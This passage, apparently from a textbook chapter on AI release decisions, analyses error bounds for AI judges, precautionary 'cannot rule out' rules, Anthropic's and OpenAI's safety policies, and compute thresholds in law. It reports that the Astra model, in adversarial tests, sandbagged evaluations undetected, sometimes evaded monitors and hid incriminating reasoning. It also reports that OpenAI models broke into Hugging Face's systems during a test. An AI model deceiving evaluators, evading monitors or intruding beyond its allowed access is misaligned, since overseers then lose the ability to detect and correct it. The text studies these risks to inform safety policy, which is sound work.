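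Human labels also avoid the need for a sensitivity floor. If people read 300 randomly chosen outputs and find none that are bad, the true rate of bad outputs is below about 1% with 95% confidence. To reach the same limit with a sensitivity floor of 0.5, the judge would have to read 600 outputs and flag none. Using the judge is much cheaper, but the resulting limit is only as reliable as the floor.

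A developer who wants to keep the cap can have people label some of the outputs the judge did not flag. In the earlier example where the cap failed, the judge missed 70% of the bad outputs, so people would find about 45 bad ones among 200 unflagged outputs. If the floor of 0.5 were right, they would expect to find at most 27, so the sample would probably reveal the mistake.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest a check with 50 to 200 fresh labels when reusing a calibration on a new model. They tried such a check on a model instructed to give unhelpful answers, using a stronger AI model's scores in place of human labels, and found that the calibrated judge overrated this model by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a sample of that size can easily miss a rare problem. If 1% of outputs are bad, there is a 37% chance that 100 random outputs include none of them, and the labels would then provide no evidence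 about the judge's sensitivity.

Human labels also contain errors, which carry over into any estimate based on them. When two people independently reviewed 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and both flagged 8 of the same conversations. The estimated defect rate would be 19% based on the first person's labels and 11% based on the second's.

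## Releasing an AI model whose dangers cannot be ruled out

An error rate describes what a system does in use. Before releasing a new model, a developer also has to decide how to handle dangerous abilities that tests neither confirm nor rule out, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Some developers have adopted a rule of applying the safeguards meant for a dangerous ability whenever tests can't rule it out. The rule doesn't require them to estimate how likely the model is to have the ability.

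### Where the burden of proof lies

Anthropic wrote this rule into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy set capability thresholds and required stricter safeguards for any model that reached one. It required the same safeguards if the company had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relied on tests specified in advance. According to the changelog in Version 3.4 (2026), the company replaced these tests in October 2024 with a requirement for an affirmative case that the model was far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary.

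Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory technique. Of 20 people who use the model, 12 succeed at a harmless version of the task. Of 20 who use only the internet, 8 succeed. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +50. Suppose also that the developer regards a difference of 25 points as dangerous. Under a plug-in rule, the developer releases the model without extra safeguards because 20 is less than 25. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the developer applies the safeguards because 25 is well inside the interval.

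A developer who minimised expected loss would also estimate how likely each difference is, how much harm it would cause and what the safeguards cost. The "cannot rule out" rule doesn't require those estimates. It amounts to choosing release with safeguards, the middle option in the release table, whenever the tests are inconclusive. It isn't a simple rule, because the developer has to run and interpret many tests. Whether it is a bounded-error rule depends on the safeguards.

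A bigger trial would narrow the interval, but slowly. If the true difference were 20 points, ruling out a difference of 25 would typically take about 740 people in each group. The closer a model is to the threshold, the more evidence the developer needs to show that it falls below it.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model released under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The company said it had not determined whether the model had reached the relevant threshold, which was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

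The tests concentrated on biology. Anthropic's *System card* describes trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, long virology tasks, and attempts to design DNA that evades screening by mail-order suppliers. In its full report on the decision, Anthropic says that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, which stand in for real weapons work. Anthropic had judged that Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3, but warned that a later model might. For Opus 4, it ruled out the need for the level above ASL-3, so even the precautionary decision depended on ruling out a greater danger.

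The safeguards were meant to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. AI classifiers scanned users' requests and the model's answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related content. Anthropic also used slower classifiers, outside intelligence and a bounty programme to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past the safeguards. It protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any classifiers.

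One of these controls comes close to a bounded-error rule. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, which makes the weights slow to copy because they are very large. If they fill a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, copying them takes at least 11 days, regardless of the attacker's skill. The bound fails if the attacker can compress the weights, remove the limit or find another way out. Anthropic described its controls as preliminary and expected to tighten the limit over time.

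The stated aim of ASL-3 was to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a field, rather than every isolated harmful answer. Anthropic's safeguards plan also exempted some users from the classifiers' restrictions. In the month of the release, the company amended its policy so that ASL-3 no longer had to protect the model's weights from sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft of the weights. That may be right, but a developer that can redefine a safeguard shortly before it becomes compulsory has some of the same freedom as a bank that chooses its own risk model.

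Anthropic reported a moderate increase in computing and said the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. In its explanation of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says it met the standard alone and at reasonable cost. Acting early also gave the company time to improve the safeguards before it was sure it needed them. It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

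### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

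OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
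|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out the Critical level. It pauses internal work with Astra that does not meet stricter security requirements and extends monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is at the Critical level |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

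The training run had stopped because of an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs for longer. Only the pause in internal work on 7 August was a direct result of the "cannot rule out" rule.

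The tests became more conclusive during August. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra took control of the target much more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built one attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

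OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added classifiers, and at first limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It also deployed monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that these monitors cover all external use in which the model operates other software, and that they require significant computing power. OpenAI warned users that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to security.

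The rule worked as intended in this case, because precautions began 25 days before the company was sure it needed them. There was no such confirmation for Opus 4, and nine months after its release Anthropic still described its models as being in a "zone of ambiguity" on biological risk. The earlier decision could still be right, since a precaution can be justified even if the danger turns out to be absent.

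### What the rule limits

The rule ensures that a developer uses safeguards whenever its tests fail to clear a model. It puts no limit on the loss if the tests wrongly clear a dangerous model or if the safeguards fail. Suppose the tests clear a dangerous model with probability *m*, and the safeguards fail with probability *f* when the developer uses them. The chance that a dangerous model reaches users without working protection is then

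*m* + (1 − *m*)*f*.

| Chance that tests clear a dangerous model | Safeguards fail 1% of the time | Safeguards fail 10% of the time | Safeguards fail 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 11% | 31% |
| 10% | 11% | 19% | 37% |
| 30% | 31% | 37% | 51% |

If safeguards fail 30% of the time, cutting the tests' error rate from 10% to 1% lowers the total error rate only from 37% to 31%. A developer can eliminate the tests' error by putting the same safeguards on every model, whatever the tests show. That rule is simpler than the "cannot rule out" rule and has a lower error bound, but it also imposes the burden of the safeguards on harmless models.

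The failure rate of the safeguards is hard to estimate. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. The same calculation for Sol gives over 99%. The real risk may be lower, because classifiers and account checks back up the model's refusals, or higher, because attackers learn from their failures.

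Safeguards can also be switched off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports Anthropic's disclosure that, over 11 months, its biological-weapons classifiers had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors. Testing how well a classifier resists attack would not reveal that some traffic never passed through it.

Tests can understate a model's abilities when testers don't draw out its best performance. On its page on policy updates, Anthropic acknowledges that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The first version of the policy also required a safety buffer, similar to an engineer's gain margin. Tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase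 in effective computing power, which accounts for both computing and improvements in method. Anthropic found that it could not confidently predict the effect of such an increase, and it dropped the specific figure in 2024.

A model might also hide its abilities. In adversarial tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. It was also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Overall, however, Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol.

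Deception matters more than ordinary test error because it can defeat two protections at once. Suppose a developer also monitors the models that pass its tests, and the tests and the monitor each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, 1% of dangerous models get past both, but if they miss the same models, 10% do. OpenAI's monitors are AI judges with the kinds of error already described, and they rely on the same written reasoning that Astra has some ability to control. Limits on network access or copying speed do not depend on that reasoning.

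### Why Anthropic moved to risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company released Opus 4, began with a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that the company would pause if necessary. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Version 3.0 removed the commitment. The company gave three main reasons.

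Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because knowledge is only part of what it takes to make a weapon. Anthropic had continued to apply safeguards in such cases, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

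Evidence that might have settled the matter took too long to gather. Anthropic supported a large trial in which people did real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study finished, more powerful models were available. A trial that finds last year's model safe is little evidence that this year's is safe, and because newer models are usually more capable, relying on the old result will tend to underestimate the danger.

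The second reason is political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would require similar safeguards as models approached the thresholds, but governments acted slowly and, in Anthropic's view, put competitiveness and economic growth first.

The third reason is that the highest safeguards would be very hard, and perhaps impossible, for one company to put in place alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, defines a security level meant to withstand the best-equipped national intelligence services. It calls that level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from the national security community.

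As models improve, tests can rule out danger in fewer of them, until the "cannot rule out" rule requires the safeguards for every model. That is tolerable when the safeguards are a small burden, as with ASL-3. But if nobody can build the required safeguards, the developer must stop indefinitely because of an inconclusive test. Anthropic argues that one developer stopping alone could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development.

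A smaller case from the same month shows that the rule works well when it is easy to follow. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a report on the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. It had already promised such reports for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

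The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow if other companies don't. The company keeps the ASL-3 protections for biological and chemical risks and sets public but non-binding safety goals. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that describes the dangers, the evidence and the safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the company avoided weighing risks against benefits in this way.

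Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an example of such an argument. Its assessment of the danger that models will act against the company's intentions rests on eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's list of threats is sufficient. The evidence for the claim about misalignment includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately corrupted training, and direct tests. Combining several such arguments justifies more confidence than any one of them only if they don't share the same blind spot. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken several claims at once.

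### Flexibility and commitment

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new policy contains no gate that a model must pass before release. The old safety levels mattered to outsiders because they constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit that it had broken a promise. The new policy instead calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong enough. Mowshowitz says a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that its argument is strong enough. He would not trust other developers to judge their own arguments either.

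He also worries that a company which no longer expects to pause may stop preparing to do so, and may then be unable to pause when it wants to.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund narrowly support Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. They say their first reaction was negative, mainly because the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken their promises without adding any transparency. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and from October 2024 the old commitment allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones.

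Given that, they think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because the second would have encouraged the company to understate how much risk it was adding.

Williams and Freund report a related argument from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. He argues that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky also thinks a Risk Report is more likely to be candid because it cannot block a release.

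This is a weakness of thresholds whose measurement the developer controls, and it has the same cause as the falling risk weights at banks. But it is at least as good a reason to take the measurement away from the developer as to remove the consequences. The new policy reduces the developer's control somewhat. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automating research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

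In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a model above the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Mowshowitz had pointed out that the first version omitted the most likely situation, a close competitor with weaker safeguards. Version 3.4 omits it too, although Anthropic now states that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

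### A threshold measured at 1.97

Anthropic soon faced a close call under the new policy. One of the policy's remaining thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration is likely. The company revised this definition in April and again in July, and admits that it has been hard to apply.

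In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The evaluation organisation METR examined the private version of the report. METR calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

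In this example, the decision depends on the burden of proof. Suppose the estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2. A plug-in rule treats the threshold as unmet because 1.97 is less than 2. With no other information, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 44%. To rule out a factor of 2 with 95% confidence, the estimate would have to be below about 1.67. Under the old burden of proof, Anthropic would have had to act as though it had crossed the threshold.

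On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that this makes sense when the evidence lags behind events, but that readers cannot check the forecasts. Anthropic kept some of them out of METR's public assessment as commercially sensitive. The declaration did not trigger an automatic pause.

Anthropic did slow down three weeks later. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for them. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training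 its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this.

These delays count against the prediction that a flexible policy would never hold anything back. They do not answer Mowshowitz's main complaint, because the company could have chosen not to delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that legislation should do part of what the old policy attempted. According to ABC News, one of his proposals would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A law that bound every developer would remove the fear of falling behind domestic rivals, though not foreign ones. It would still require tests that can show whether a model has reached a threshold.

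### Computing power as a first filter

Legislators have so far relied on the amount of computation used in training, which is much easier to measure than a model's dangers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers can roughly estimate the number before training starts by multiplying the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one.

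Each threshold is a simple rule that uses one input and doesn't require testing the model. Neither has a proven bound on its errors. Proving one would require knowing the most dangerous model a developer could build with 10²⁵ operations, which nobody knows because it depends on training methods that people have yet to invent.

Both laws use the threshold to determine which developers have further duties, not which models are safe to release. In Europe, a developer above the threshold must notify the authorities, evaluate the model and reduce serious risks. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model as risky on other grounds. California requires developers above its threshold to publish information about a new model when they deploy it, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. A false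 alarm leads to some paperwork and testing. A miss is more serious because the developer of a dangerous model may not be required to look for the danger.

Anthropic's policy also once used computing power as a filter. It required a full set of tests whenever effective computing power had grown fourfold, or after a fixed period of other improvements. Mowshowitz observes that the third version dropped these checkpoints.

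The most obvious way for a developer to stay under a fixed limit is to train slightly less. Using 15 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion would bring the model above down to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold, with little loss of ability. This would lower the measure much more than the risk, as when a bank buys assets with low risk weights.

Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the computing. The European Act's recitals count the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but a developer that uses another company's model may not know how much was used.

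A model can also gain ability after training. If it solves a problem 20% of the time, and a program can check the answers, ten independent attempts will produce a solution 89% of the time. The extra computing for these attempts does not count towards a limit on training, even under California's definition, which includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer.

A fixed threshold goes out of date even if no developer tries to evade it. Anthropic's policy illustrates its definition of faster progress with a year in which developers use three times as much computing and methods become three times as efficient. If methods kept improving at that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years and one month, a tenth of the Californian threshold. A developer that now trains with 10²⁴ operations and triples its computing each year would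 cross the European threshold in the same time, even if its models were by then unremarkable. The filter would therefore miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones more often.

Legislators anticipated some of these problems. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, and from 2027 a Californian state department must review the definitions every year and recommend updates. Raising the threshold would spare more harmless models but let through more small models with dangerous abilities, and lowering it would do the reverse. No threshold can correct both errors, so the filter also needs another way to include small models that perform unusually well in tests, such as the Commission's power to designate models.
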